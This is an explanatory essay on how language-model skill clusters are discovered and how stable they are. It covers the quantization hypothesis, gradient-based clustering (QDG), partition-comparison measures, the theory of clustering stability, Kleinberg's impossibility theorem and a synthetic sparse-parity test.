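# Stability and granularity of skill clusters discovered in language models

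## How language model skills are clustered without labels

Skill clustering methods group a language model's individual predictions so that those in one group appear to draw on the same piece of knowledge or the same ability. Researchers interpret the groups as skills, such as continuing a sequence of numbers or closing an HTML tag. Other research on skills starts with a list written by a person and assigns training examples to each skill on it. Clustering does not need such a list, so it could in principle find skills that nobody would have thought to name. However, the groups depend on the researcher's choices, such as how many groups to ask for. Researchers do not yet know how much the groups change when one of those choices changes, or whether any one level of detail is the right one.

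A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It uses the tokens so far (the context) to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The per-token loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in units called nats. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69 nats. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The gradient of the loss on one token lists how fast that loss would change with each parameter. An activation is a number that the model computes while processing a particular text. Unlike the parameters of a trained model, activations vary from text to text.

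A skill cluster is a set of token predictions that an algorithm groups together because the model appears to handle them similarly.

### The quantization hypothesis

The main reason to expect such groups comes from research on scale. As developers enlarge language models and train them on more text, the average loss falls smoothly, close to a power law (one quantity varying as a fixed power of another). But particular abilities sometimes seem to appear abruptly. Michaud, Liu, Girit and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a way for both to be true.

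The quantization hypothesis has three parts. First, predicting text depends on a very large number of discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, each of which a model has either learned or not. Second, quanta can be ranked by how much they lower the average loss, and scaling up a model lets it learn more of them in that order. Third, the frequencies at which quanta help with prediction follow a power law, so a few are needed constantly and many only rarely. Michaud (2023) explained in a talk that the name refers to Max Planck's quanta of energy and is unrelated to the usual engineering sense of quantization, which is storing a model's numbers at lower precision.

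The smooth loss curve is the average of many abrupt steps, one for each skill learned. Suppose the k-th quantum helps predict a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(1+α), with α > 0, and that learning it lowers the loss on those tokens from b to a. A model with the first n quanta then has an average loss of a, plus (b − a) times the share of tokens whose quantum it still lacks. That share shrinks roughly as 1/n^α, so the average loss approaches a as a power law. Across the Pythia models, a family of openly released language models, the 2023 team measured an exponent of 0.083 for loss against parameter count. If the number of quanta a model can hold grows in proportion to its parameters, the frequencies of the quanta should follow a power law with exponent −1.083. Because α is so small, doubling the number of quanta removes only about 6 per cent of the remaining removable loss.

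*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) builds on the same assumptions to derive a formula for loss when both parameters and unique text are limited, on the basis that each limits how many skills a model can learn. The assumptions do not determine a unique combined formula, and the paper presents its version as a smooth interpolation motivated by the quanta picture. The claim about the order in which skills are learned is more contested. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) presents the frequency ranking alongside rival accounts, including one in which composition or imbalance between tasks produces "domino" effects and another in which broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill.

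This arithmetic assumes that quanta exist and have certain frequencies, but it doesn't identify any of them, and the result would be the same whatever they were. The search for clusters is an attempt to identify them. Michaud and colleagues argue that, if the hypothesis is correct, understanding a network reduces to enumerating its quanta, and that an automatic method for finding them would give interpretability researchers a list of things worth studying. Michaud observed in the talk that these researchers currently tend either to pick part of a network and ask what it does, or to pick a behaviour and look for the mechanism behind it. Neither approach determines which parts or behaviours are the right ones to pick.

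The 2023 paper uses terms from genetics to distinguish monogenic tokens, whose prediction depends on one quantum, from polygenic tokens, whose prediction depends on several. The team compared the loss on individual tokens across model sizes. On some tokens, the loss drops at one particular size, as the hypothesis would suggest for a monogenic token. More often it improves at several sizes, and the team concludes that most tokens are probably polygenic, with a spectrum between the extremes. They acknowledge that both labels presuppose the hypothesis. They also had only one training run per model size, so an apparently sharp drop might be noise that would average out over several runs.

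### Quanta Discovery from Gradients

The same paper introduced Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG), a method for finding quanta. It rests on the intuition that if a model uses the same internal module for two predictions, slightly changing the parameters in that module should change both losses in a similar way, so the two gradients should point in similar directions. If the model uses different modules, the large entries of the two gradients should fall in different places, so the gradients should hardly overlap. QDG therefore uses gradient similarity as a proxy for shared modules, though the authors call this proxy crude.

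1. Choose the tokens. They took 10,000, each with its context, from the test portion of the Pile, a large public collection of text that includes web pages, code, scientific papers and legal documents. They kept only tokens that the model predicted with a loss under 0.1 nats, which means a probability above roughly 0.90.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each token, leaving out a few groups of parameters. The model was the smallest in the Pythia family at the time, with 19 million parameters besides those that translate tokens into vectors and back.
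3. Divide each gradient by its own length, so that only its direction counts.
4. For each pair of tokens, multiply the two normalised gradients entry by entry and add up the products. The total is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite directions. Ten thousand tokens make almost 50 million pairs.
5. Convert each cosine c into an angular similarity, 1 − arccos(c)/π, which runs from 0 to 1.
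6. Run spectral clustering on the table of similarities, with the number of clusters, K, set to 400.
7. Read the tokens in each cluster, in context, and judge whether they have a reason in common.

The choice of tokens affects the clusters. Michaud and colleagues set a loss threshold for two reasons. A model that predicts a token badly may have no mechanism for it, which leaves nothing to cluster by, and they suspected that very low loss is a sign of a monogenic token. They also removed copying cases, meaning tokens that complete a three-token sequence already present earlier in the context, because these were common enough to crowd out other skills and QDG grouped them poorly in early experiments. They described their copying filter as not very comprehensive. The clusters therefore describe the easy predictions of a very small model, and may be a poor guide to its behaviour on harder text,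 where a skill might be half learned or several might have to work together.

Step 5 leaves even unrelated tokens strongly linked. Two gradients at right angles have a cosine of 0, and since arccos(0) is π/2, their angular similarity is 0.5. A cosine of 0.5, which would be a strong resemblance for gradients with this many entries, becomes 0.667. Unrelated tokens therefore have a link three quarters as strong as the link between closely related ones. With 400 clusters and 10,000 tokens, the average cluster has 25 members. If a token has a cosine of 0.5 to each of the 24 others in its cluster and 0 to everything else, its links inside the cluster add up to 16 and its links to the other 9,975 tokens add up to nearly 5,000. Only about 0.3 per cent of its connection weight is then inside its own cluster. An algorithm can still find groups, because a perfectly even background favours no particular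 division, but those groups depend on small differences on top of a large constant.

Spectral clustering treats the tokens as a network in which every pair is linked, with each link weighted by the pair's similarity. It tries to cut the network into K pieces while severing as little link weight as possible relative to the total weight of each piece. Checking every possible division would take far too long, so the algorithm solves an easier, approximate problem. *Spectral Bridges*, a paper on a variant for large datasets, describes the method as a relaxed version of cutting a graph. The relaxed version gives each token a set of coordinates instead of assigning it to one piece. These coordinates come from the eigenvectors of a matrix that encodes the link weights (directions that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning). If the K pieces had no links between them, all the tokens in a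 piece would land on the same spot. Weak links between the pieces spread each spot into a cloud of points.

A second algorithm, k-means, then groups the tokens into K clusters. It places K centres among the points, assigns each token to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its tokens, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The centres start at random positions, so where they end up can depend on the seed, the number that fixes a procedure's random choices. K-means also produces K clusters even when the points form no distinct groups, so a researcher who asks for 400 clusters will get 400 regardless of the data's structure.

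QDG takes a lot of computation and memory. Spectral clustering on a full table of pairwise similarities needs memory that grows with the square of the number of tokens, and each gradient has one entry for every parameter it covers. Computing the similarities for 10,000 tokens took a few hours on one A100 graphics processor, and the team did this only a handful of times. They judged QDG "neither very principled nor scalable" and expected better methods to follow.

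Many of the 400 clusters made sense. In the talk, Michaud called the clusters interesting but said that "not all of them are meaningful". The best-known cluster contains different number tokens that each continue a numerical sequence, so the model seems to be applying a rule. Another contains line breaks in text with a fixed line length, which the model can predict well only by doing something like counting characters. Most clusters each consist of predictions of a single token. Michaud and colleagues checked these by hand and found that the examples in a cluster usually shared more than the token, because their contexts gave a coherent reason to predict it. They also ran QDG with K = 400 on TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on simple children's stories. Many of its clusters reflected stock phrases, such as "time" after "Once upon a". A few were more interesting, such as one in which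 the model has to choose a noun that the story has already mentioned.

QDG assigns every token to exactly one cluster. That would suit monogenic tokens, but the same paper argues that most tokens are polygenic. The authors call the assumption that each clustered token depends on a single quantum "likely unrealistic". The loss threshold may reduce this problem if tokens with low loss tend to depend on one quantum, but the authors offered that link as an intuition and did not test it.

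### Other vectors and other choices

Researchers can turn a token into a vector using gradients, but they have used activations for longer. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites Dalvi and colleagues, who in 2022 found 1,000 clusters in the activations of BERT, a 110-million-parameter model that learns by filling in missing words.

Tokens can also be clustered by their loss histories, meaning the loss on each token at successive points in training. If the loss on two tokens falls at the same time, the model may have just learned a skill needed to predict both. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) clusters these histories both directly and after a technique called POLCA has split them along separate directions in parameter space. The split can reveal a sudden improvement while the ordinary loss on the token is changing smoothly.

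Gordon and colleagues cluster tokens by their susceptibilities. They sample many slightly altered versions of a trained model's parameters. For each attention head, a component that carries information from one position in the text to another, they measure how a quantity tied to that head varies with the loss on a given token across these samples. The result estimates how the head would respond if that token, in that context, had slightly more weight in the data. The token's vector consists of one such number per head. Gradient clusters and susceptibility clusters are related, and Gordon and colleagues note that the relationship would be formal if the loss landscape were nondegenerate, meaning roughly that every change to the parameters made some difference to the loss.

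Placed side by side, the two methods show how many decisions stand between a model and its list of skills.

| Choice | Michaud and colleagues | Gordon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Smallest Pythia at the time, 19 million non-embedding parameters | Pythia-14M, a smaller model |
| Tokens | 10,000, with low loss and copying cases removed | 780,000, in equal numbers from 13 parts of the Pile |
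| Vector for each token | Gradient of the loss | Susceptibility of each attention head |
| Similarity | Angular, for every pair | Based on distance, for near neighbours only |
| Clustering | Spectral, then k-means | Repeated search for well-separated sets |
| What sets the granularity | K, fixed at 400 | Separation threshold and number of neighbours |
| Labelling | People read examples | A language model drafts labels, people review them |

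Other choices include the random seeds for clustering and for training the model itself, and the set of layers or parameters that contribute to the vector. The quantization hypothesis specifies almost none of these choices. It doesn't specify K, the number of clusters, and the 2023 team could not tell in advance which value to use.

A method without K still depends on a chosen setting. Gordon and colleagues look for sets with low conductance, the share of a set's connection weight that leads out of it, and discard sets above a threshold. This leaves 510 clusters. The threshold affects the number of clusters, which K sets directly in QDG. They report that their results hold under reasonable variations of the settings, but acknowledge that other settings could move the cluster boundaries. They also subtract from each vector the part common to all tokens, which would otherwise dominate the distances.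 QDG has no such step, so its background similarity of 0.5 remains.

### What the clusters might be

On one view, the clusters approximate real, discrete units, or quanta. If so, a model has a definite set of skills, better methods should converge on it, and disagreement between methods measures their error. Abrupt drops in the loss on single tokens give this view some support, as do clusters that embody a rule, such as the one for number sequences. But even if quanta are real, the clusters may not be stable. For example, predicting the number 5 in a numbered list in a document written in LaTeX, a typesetting language, might draw on one quantum for continuing sequences and another for LaTeX conventions. A partition must assign the token to only one of them, and a slight change in the similarity measure could switch the assignment even though the model hasn't changed.

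A more modest position treats a clustering as one useful description among several. The theory in *Towards Spectroscopy* fits this view fairly well, although Gordon and colleagues do not put it in these terms. They describe text as having modes, which are patterns of varying strength that explain why certain tokens follow certain contexts. They show that each token's vector is a weighted mixture of the model's responses to these modes. A cluster forms where many tokens have the same dominant mode and the model responds strongly to it. A token with two modes of similar weight does not clearly belong to any one cluster.

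Skills might also nest or combine. Michaud and colleagues modelled quanta as independent but thought a hierarchical graph of dependencies might be closer to the truth. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the hypothesis leaves the compositional structure of skills largely unexplored and that the clusters from discovery methods often match no interpretable skill. Quotation marks show how nesting could affect the count of skills. In Pythia-14M, Gordon and colleagues found at least four clusters of closing quotation marks, two of opening marks, and another, far from the closing marks of ordinary prose, made up mostly of quotation marks in code and HTML. These could be counted as seven skills, three, or one, and each count could be right for some purpose.

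Alternatively, the clusters may be arbitrary cuts in a continuum. Michaud and colleagues say that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They grant that a smooth underlying process might explain scaling more simply than a large stock of discrete quanta with most tokens highly polygenic, meaning that predicting them depends on many quanta. If a crowd is sorted by height into ten bands, the people in each band will be alike in height even though the crowd has no natural divisions. Neighbouring predictions in a continuum would likewise tend to share a theme that a person reading them would find. The coherence of the clusters, which is most of what step 7 can establish, is therefore weak evidence for discrete units. Testing whether the borders stay in place when K, the seed or the similarity measure changes is more informative, provided the score for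 comparing two clusterings corrects for chance agreement.

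## What agreement between clusterings can and cannot prove

The simplest way to compare two partitions of the same tokens is to count the pairs of tokens on which they agree, meaning that both partitions put the two tokens together or both keep them apart. The Rand index is the share of all pairs on which they agree. It is misleading when there are many clusters, because almost every pair is apart in both partitions. Suppose we split 10,000 tokens at random into 400 equal clusters, then do it again independently. Each split puts only about 0.24 per cent of pairs together, so the two splits agree on about 99.5 per cent of pairs even though they are unrelated. The index tends towards 1 as the number of clusters grows, which *Adjusted Concordance Index* (2015) lists among the problems that led the statisticians Hubert and Arabie to propose a corrected version in 1985.

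Their version, the adjusted Rand index (ARI), subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. Let P be the number of pairs that the first partition puts together, Q the number that the second puts together, S the number that both put together, and N the number of all pairs. Then

ARI = (S − PQ/N) / ((P + Q)/2 − PQ/N)

S is the sum of n_ij(n_ij − 1)/2 over every i and j, where n_ij is the number of tokens in both cluster i of the first partition and cluster j of the second, as in the formula in *Optimal Variable Clustering for High-Dimensional Matrix Valued Data* (2021). PQ/N is the average value S would have if the tokens were shuffled among the clusters without changing the number or sizes of the clusters. *Element-centric clustering comparison unifies overlaps and hierarchy* (2017) calls this the permutation model. Identical partitions score 1, shuffled ones average 0, and a negative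 score means less agreement than chance.

ARI counts pairs of tokens, so large clusters affect it more than small ones. A cluster of 1,000 tokens contains 499,500 pairs, while a cluster of 10 contains 45. *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs* (2019) shows that ARI is a weighted average of scores for the individual clusters, and that the large clusters mostly determine it. Two clusterings that agree on a few broad skills could therefore have a high ARI even if they disagree on hundreds of small ones.

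### Finer splits and real disagreements

ARI has another problem when the two partitions differ in K. Take six tokens, numbered 1 to 6, and let partition A split them into {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}. Partition B is {1,2}, {3}, {4,5}, {6}. It refines A, meaning that every cluster of B lies inside a cluster of A. Partition C is {1,4}, {2,5}, {3}, {6}. It has the same cluster sizes as B, but each of its pairs joins two tokens that A separates.

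Six tokens make 15 pairs. A puts 6 of them together and B puts 2 together, so chance would produce 6 × 2 / 15 = 0.8 shared pairs. B shares 2 with A, which gives an ARI of (2 − 0.8) / (4 − 0.8) = 0.375. C shares none, which gives (0 − 0.8) / (4 − 0.8) = −0.25. ARI ranks B above C, but someone who saw only the 0.375 would probably conclude that A and B mostly disagree, even though B only splits A's clusters into smaller ones. The problem persists at realistic sizes. If 10,000 tokens are split into 100 equal clusters and each cluster is then cut into four equal parts, the ARI between the two partitions is only 0.39.

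Conditional entropy separates finer splitting from disagreement. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(A|B), the conditional entropy of A given B, is the average uncertainty about a token's cluster in A that remains for someone who knows its cluster in B:

H(A|B) = −Σ p(i,j) log₂ [p(i,j) / p(j)]

Here p(i,j) is the share of tokens in both cluster i of A and cluster j of B, and p(j) is the share in cluster j of B. A token's cluster in B determines its cluster in A, so H(A|B) is 0. Under C, a token in {1,4} or {2,5} could belong to either cluster of A, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Four of the six tokens are in those two clusters, so H(A|C) is 4/6, or about 0.67 bits.

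The variation of information (VI) is the sum of two conditional entropies, H(A|B) + H(B|A) (*Pairwise Adjusted Mutual Information*, 2021). Meila introduced it in *Comparing Clusterings by the Variation of Information* and showed that it is a true metric, so going from one partition to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. However, the sum hides how much each direction contributes. The VI between A and B is 0.92 bits, and all of it comes from the extra detail in B. For comparisons across K, the two terms are more informative than their sum.

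Conditional entropy can also be low simply because B's clusters are small. If B put every token in its own cluster, H(A|B) would be 0 for any A. If B instead paired off 10,000 tokens at random, knowing a token's pair would leave at most 1 bit of uncertainty about which of 400 equal clusters in A it belongs to, compared with 8.6 bits without that knowledge, even though the pairing is meaningless. *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison* stresses correcting such measures for chance, especially when there are few items per cluster.

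The adjusted Wallace index measures containment and corrects for chance. The plain Wallace index, W, is the share of the pairs together in B that are also together in A. With P and N as before, the adjusted version is (W − P/N) / (1 − P/N), which is 1 for B and −0.67 for C. In the other direction, from A to B, it is 0.23. *Understanding partition comparison indices* shows that ARI is the harmonic mean of the adjusted values in the two directions, so the ARI of 0.375 averages perfect containment of B in A with poor containment of A in B.

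| Compared with A | B, the refinement | C, the crossing partition |
|---|---|---|
| Rand index | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| ARI | 0.375 | −0.25 |
| Entropy of A given the partition | 0 bits | 0.67 bits |
| Entropy of the partition given A | 0.92 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Variation of information | 0.92 bits | 2.25 bits |
| Adjusted Wallace, partition into A | 1 | −0.67 |
| Minimal matching distance | 0.33 | 0.67 |

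### Matching clusters one by one

All of these scores describe whole partitions. To find out whether a particular cluster reappears, a researcher has to decide which cluster in the other partition is its counterpart. The labels don't help, since cluster 17 in one run need not correspond to cluster 17 in the next. The Hungarian algorithm pairs clusters one to one to maximize their total overlap, without trying every pairing. The minimal matching distance is the share of tokens that fall outside these overlaps. Between A and B, the best pairing leaves out tokens 3 and 6, so the distance is one third.

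Matching evaluates each cluster separately, which is usually what someone interested in a specific skill wants. But it counts refinement as disagreement. If one partition has 400 clusters and the other has 800, at least 400 of the finer clusters have no partner, even if every finer cluster fits entirely inside a coarser one.

Conductance doesn't need a second partition. It measures how well a cluster stands apart in the network of similarities. For a set of tokens S,

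conductance(S) = cut(S) / min(vol(S), vol(rest))

where cut(S) is the total weight of the links from S to other tokens, and vol(S) adds up the link weights of every token in S, so that a link inside S counts twice, once from each end. For any set with less than half of the network's total, this is the share of its weight that leads out. Give every link inside the clusters of A a weight of 1, and every other link a weight of 0.1. Then {1,2,3} has a conductance of 0.13, {1,2} has 0.57 and {1,4} has 0.96.

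Conductance depends heavily on how the researcher expresses similarity. The 25-token cluster in the earlier QDG example has a conductance of 0.997 when the link weights are angular similarities, but 0, meaning perfect separation, when they are cosines.

### Stability

Researchers often use such scores to test whether a clustering survives a change that should not matter. Von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, defines the instability of an algorithm that makes K clusters from n items as

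Instab(K, n) = E[d(C_K(S), C_K(S′))]

S and S′ are two samples of n items from the same source, and C_K(S) is the clustering the algorithm produces from S. d is a distance between clusterings, such as the minimal matching distance, and E is the average over all pairs of samples. An instability of 0 means that the algorithm always produces the same clustering. For skill clusters, S and S′ could be two draws of tokens. The same formula works for other incidental choices, such as the seed, if S and S′ stand for two runs that differ in that choice.

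In practice researchers have only one sample, so they make altered copies of it by taking subsamples or adding noise, cluster each copy, and average the distances between the resulting clusterings. Because two subsamples may contain different tokens, researchers can either compare the clusterings on the tokens they share or extend each clustering to the other's tokens, for example by assigning every new token to the nearest centre. A large alteration destroys the structure, while a very small one makes any method look stable. Von Luxburg adds that instability tends to rise with K even on data with no clusters, so raw scores at different values of K are not comparable without a correction, such as dividing by the instability on structureless data.

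Stability is appealing because it seems to select K without anyone having to define a cluster. If the data form four separate groups at the corners of a square, only K = 4 gives the same clusters on every sample. With K = 2, an algorithm might divide the square vertically on one sample and horizontally on the next. With K = 5, it has to split one of the four groups, and which one it splits will vary.

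The theory is less encouraging. Consider an idealised version of k-means that always finds the best possible positions for its K centres, meaning those with the smallest average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. Von Luxburg presents a result, first proved by Ben-David and others in 2006, about what happens to this version as the sample grows:

- If there is exactly one best set of positions for the whole source of data, instability falls to 0.
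- If several sets tie for best, instability stays above 0.

If there is one optimum, the centres fall in nearly the same places for every large sample, so any two clusterings are nearly identical. If several optima tie, small accidents of sampling determine which one the algorithm finds. The theorem does not depend on whether K is the right number. Exact ties come mostly from symmetry, which is rare in natural data, so the idealised algorithm becomes stable for practically every K once the sample is large enough, an interpretation von Luxburg calls "distressing".

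A clustering can be stable even when the number of clusters is wrong. Suppose three equally large, tight groups of points lie on a line at 0, 2 and 10, and we look for two clusters. Merging the groups at 0 and 2 gives an average squared distance of about 0.67, while merging those at 2 and 10 gives about 10.7. The k-means optimum therefore merges 0 and 2 on every reasonably large sample, so K = 2 is stable despite being wrong. The ordinary k-means algorithm also finds this solution, whichever two of the groups its centres start in. If the groups are instead at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the three possible mergers tie, and two samples disagree about two thirds of the time. Each disagreement has a minimal matching distance of one third, so instability settles at about 0.22, which reveals the wrong K that went undetected on the line.

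The same problem affects data with no groups, such as the crowd sorted by height. If the heights follow a bell curve, k-means has exactly one best way to divide them into ten bands, so with enough people it would put the borders in the same places every time. A continuum of predictions could produce reproducible skill clusters in the same way.

At a finite sample size, stability still gives some information about where the cluster borders lie. When a border shifts a little, only points near it can change clusters. If the borders stay within a thin strip with probability 1 − δ, instability is at most 2δ plus the share of the data inside the strip. High instability therefore suggests that borders run through crowded regions, as they must when the number of clusters, K, is so large that the algorithm splits real groups. Von Luxburg thinks that low instability usually indicates borders in sparse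 regions, but there are constructed counterexamples in which the cluster centres vary only in directions parallel to the border.

Ordinary k-means also varies because it can get stuck in a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Von Luxburg calls switches between such solutions jumping, and small shifts of one solution's borders jittering. Jumping can help to expose a wrong K. For two well-separated bell curves on a line, suitable random starts give a stable result with K = 2. With K = 3, the algorithm splits one curve in about half the runs and the other curve in the rest. When K is too small, stability depends on details such as group sizes. In one of von Luxburg's examples, with three groups and K = 2, the algorithm nearly always merged the same two groups when all three were equally large. When one group held 60 per cent of the points, which groups it merged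 varied from run to run.

Von Luxburg expects jumping to matter more than jittering. Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues (2020) disagree in *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off*, because in practice people choose starting positions carefully and keep the best of many runs, which makes k-means nearly deterministic. It then behaves more like the idealised algorithm, whose stability doesn't reveal when K is too small. They suggest requiring that the partition be stable and that no cluster in it have a stable partition of its own. In the example on the line, the merged cluster fails this test because it splits reliably into the groups at 0 and 2. The test is sensible if there is one correct level of detail, but if skills nest, a broad skill would fail just because it contains real narrower skills.

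It is unclear how much of this theory applies to QDG. The result about unique optima extends to spectral clustering, provided its solutions converge as data accumulate, but the results about random starts are specific to k-means. QDG also used 400 clusters, and von Luxburg warns that the practical conclusions hold for around 10 clusters but not for around 100. She calls the question of whether a data set contains 100 or 105 clusters "pretty useless".

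### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Two methods can each be perfectly stable and still disagree with each other. Ben-David (2018), in *Clustering*, considers the choice of method the most significant challenge in the field, because different algorithms often give drastically different results. A theorem from 2002 helps to explain why nobody has found one method that meets every reasonable demand. Kleinberg, in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered any function that takes the distances between a set of points and returns a partition, and set three conditions:

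- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number does not change the partition.
- Richness: for every possible partition, there are some distances that produce it.
- Consistency: shrinking distances inside the clusters and stretching distances between them does not change the partition.

Kleinberg proved that no function meets all three. For example, two points have only one distance between them, and rescaling can turn any positive distance into any other, so a scale-invariant function must either always join the points or always separate them.

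With more points, the conflict is about granularity. Suppose that a function is scale-invariant and consistent, and that it can return both A and its refinement B from the six-token example. By consistency, it must return A whenever the distances inside A's clusters are small enough and those between them are large enough, and the same goes for B. Let the distances be tiny inside {1,2} and {4,5}, middling from 3 to 1 and 2 and from 6 to 4 and 5, and huge between the two halves. With suitable numbers, the middling distances are small enough for the function to return A. Now multiply every distance by a large factor. The middling distances become large enough to separate clusters of B, while the tiny ones, if they started tiny enough, are still small, so the function must return B. But only the scale has changed, so by scale-invariance it must also return A, which is a contradiction.

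A scale-invariant and consistent clustering function therefore cannot return a partition for one set of distances and a refinement of that partition for another. Suppose the quotation marks in Pythia-14M could form one cluster, three or seven, with the finer clusters nested in the coarser ones and all other clusters unchanged. Such a function could return at most one of these three clusterings, however the distances changed.

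Single linkage, which repeatedly joins the closest points, can meet any two of the conditions, depending on when it stops. Stopping at a fixed number of clusters violates richness, stopping at a fixed distance violates scale invariance, and stopping at a fixed fraction of the largest distance violates consistency. K-means violates both richness and consistency. In Kleinberg's example, the two clusters are a large group and a small one. Compressing the large group into two tight halves should make it a better cluster, but the best positions for the two centres are then one in each half, so the small group no longer has its own cluster.

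Kleinberg presents the theorem as a set of trade-offs that distinguish clustering methods. It doesn't make clustering impossible or show whether the groups in a particular data set are real. It also doesn't predict instability, since single linkage has no random step. Kleinberg shows that the result fails if one condition is loosened. Some functions meet all the conditions if the partition may become either finer or coarser when distances shrink within clusters and grow between them.

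Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, argue that Kleinberg's impossibility result comes mostly from his formalism. In their example, six good clusters move apart until they form three distant pairs. Three clusters now describe the data better than six, even though none of the six has become worse, but consistency forbids the switch. They propose scoring partitions instead of requiring a function to choose one. Consistency then requires only that a change favouring the original partition never lower its score, and another partition's score may rise by more. The revised conditions are compatible, since they are all met by a measure that compares each point's distance to its own cluster's centre with its distance to the next nearest centre. However, several different measures satisfy the conditions, so they do not single out one best partition.

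Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn, in *Clustering Redemption Beyond the Impossibility of Kleinberg's Axioms*, keep the clustering function but require consistency only when the right number of clusters has not changed. They define the right number as the K for which going from K − 1 to K clusters reduces the clustering objective by the largest proportion. Single linkage then meets all the conditions. K-means meets them when the clusters are similar in size and each point is more than 5.3 times as far from any other centre as from its own. Polygenic tokens would be a problem for this distance requirement, because a token that draws equally on two skills should be about equally far from both centres.

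Their rule for the right number of groups is also a choice. For the groups at 0, 2 and 10, it ranks K = 3 above K = 2 if each group has a standard deviation of 0.1, but the order reverses at 0.3, even though the groups are clearly separate in both cases. The replies remove the contradiction by letting the level of detail vary or by adding a rule to set it, but for skill clusters the level of detail is what is in dispute.

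### Whether there are true clusters

*What are the true clusters?* (Hennig, 2015) argues that what counts as a true cluster depends on the purpose of the clustering, so the researcher has to choose a definition. One example is a mixture of five bell-shaped components that has four peaks and, at a suitable cut-off, three regions of high density. K-means with five clusters divides the data in yet another way, which doesn't follow the five components. Each answer is correct for some purpose. K-means suits someone who wants a few typical points to represent the rest, but not someone looking for dense regions.

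Hennig lists 13 properties that people may want from clusters, including stability, small distances within clusters, large gaps between them, and a low number of clusters. These properties can conflict. For example, stability is often easier to achieve with a few broad clusters than with many homogeneous ones. *An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods* (2021), which covers 42 real data sets, treats each method as having its own implicit definition of a cluster, rather than as better or worse in general. Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering*, argue that nobody can judge a clustering without knowing what its user wants to do with it. An interpretability researcher studying one mechanism at a time may need very narrow clusters, while someone balancing the skills in a training set may prefer a few dozen broad ones, and both can be right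 about the model.

A realist can accept that the token vectors alone do not settle the matter. Biologists often define a species by interbreeding and treat similar genes or bodies as evidence of it. They can be wrong about where one species ends and another begins, whatever they want the classification for. Similarly, a quantum is supposed to be something the model has learned, and similar gradients are only evidence that two predictions use it. Once a researcher specifies what counts as using the same mechanism, whether two predictions do so is a fact about the model.

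Hennig's position leaves room for this. Hennig calls such aims realist, as opposed to constructive aims, where the researcher just needs a convenient division. The underlying idea, borrowed from the philosopher Hasok Chang, is that reality is whatever is not subject to one's will. But the example of species also shows a limit of realist aims. Biologists still disagree about what a species is, and classify at several levels, from subspecies up to families. A researcher would likewise have to decide how much of a mechanism two predictions must share to belong in the same cluster. The predictions might depend on the same attention head early in the model and on different ones later.

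No sample of tokens, however large, could rule out further structure inside a cluster, at least if clusters are peaks in a distribution. Hennig cites a 1988 result by the statistician David Donoho: for any distribution with k peaks, there are others with many more peaks that are so similar that no amount of data could distinguish them. But researchers can also open up a trained model and alter it, so the realist's best evidence would come from experiments on the mechanism rather than from clustering more tokens. I think the realist is right that a cluster can misrepresent a specified mechanism, but this does not mean that one value of K is correct for the whole model.

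### What stability is worth as evidence

If a cluster's members change with the seed, its border depends partly on the seed, so a realist cannot attribute that border to the model, and someone with a practical purpose cannot rely on it. This is evidence against the cluster as drawn, but not necessarily against the underlying structure. Dividing the three groups in the equilateral triangle into two clusters gives unstable results even though the groups are real, and a polygenic token may move between two clusters that are otherwise stable.

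Stability is weak evidence that a cluster is real, because many artefacts are also stable. Suppose that clusters matching a real mechanism reappear in 95 per cent of reruns, and arbitrary cuts in 80 per cent. One reappearance then multiplies the odds that a cluster is real by only about 1.2, while one failure to reappear divides them by four. These rates are invented, but the theorem about unique optima and the example of the heights both suggest that arbitrary cuts will reappear very often when there is plenty of data. Repeating the same procedure on more tokens would make them reappear even more often. A more useful test is to change something that should alter artefacts but not clusters that match a mechanism, such as the similarity measure, and to check how often arbitrary cuts survive the same change.

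## Tests on tasks whose true skills are known

Nobody has a list of the skills needed to predict ordinary text, so nobody can check whether a clustering of Pythia's tokens matches the true skills. Researchers can instead build a task out of separate skills, train a model on it, and see whether clustering recovers those skills. A method that fails on such a task is unlikely to do better on text. Success is better evidence that a method works on text when the planted skills closely resemble real ones.

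### QDG on multitask sparse parity

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* tests QDG on multitask sparse parity, a task whose skills are known. Each input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500, the control bits, is 1, and its position determines which of 500 subtasks the network has to solve. The other 100 are task bits, each 0 or 1 at random. Every subtask has its own fixed set of three task bits, and the answer is whether their sum is odd or even. For example, when control bit 17 is 1, the network might have to add up task bits 4, 31 and 88. The network has to learn these positions from examples. Each input is monogenic by construction because it needs exactly one skill.

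The i-th most common subtask appears with probability proportional to 1/i^1.4, which imitates the power law that the quantization hypothesis predicts for quanta. Michaud and colleagues trained a network with a single hidden layer of 500 units, took 10,000 samples that it solved with almost no loss, and ran QDG on them.

Gradients were more alike, on average, within a subtask than between subtasks, and sorting the table of similarities by true subtask showed this clearly. But QDG made the clusters too even in size, presumably by splitting common subtasks, merging rare ones, or both. On a plot of log size against log rank, the true subtasks have a slope of −1.4, while the clusters had a slope of about −1.1. These slopes imply that the 100th largest group is about 25 times smaller than the 10th among the true subtasks, but only about 13 times smaller among the clusters. Spectral clustering favors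 even sizes because it weighs each cut against the total link weight of the resulting cluster, which discourages very small clusters.

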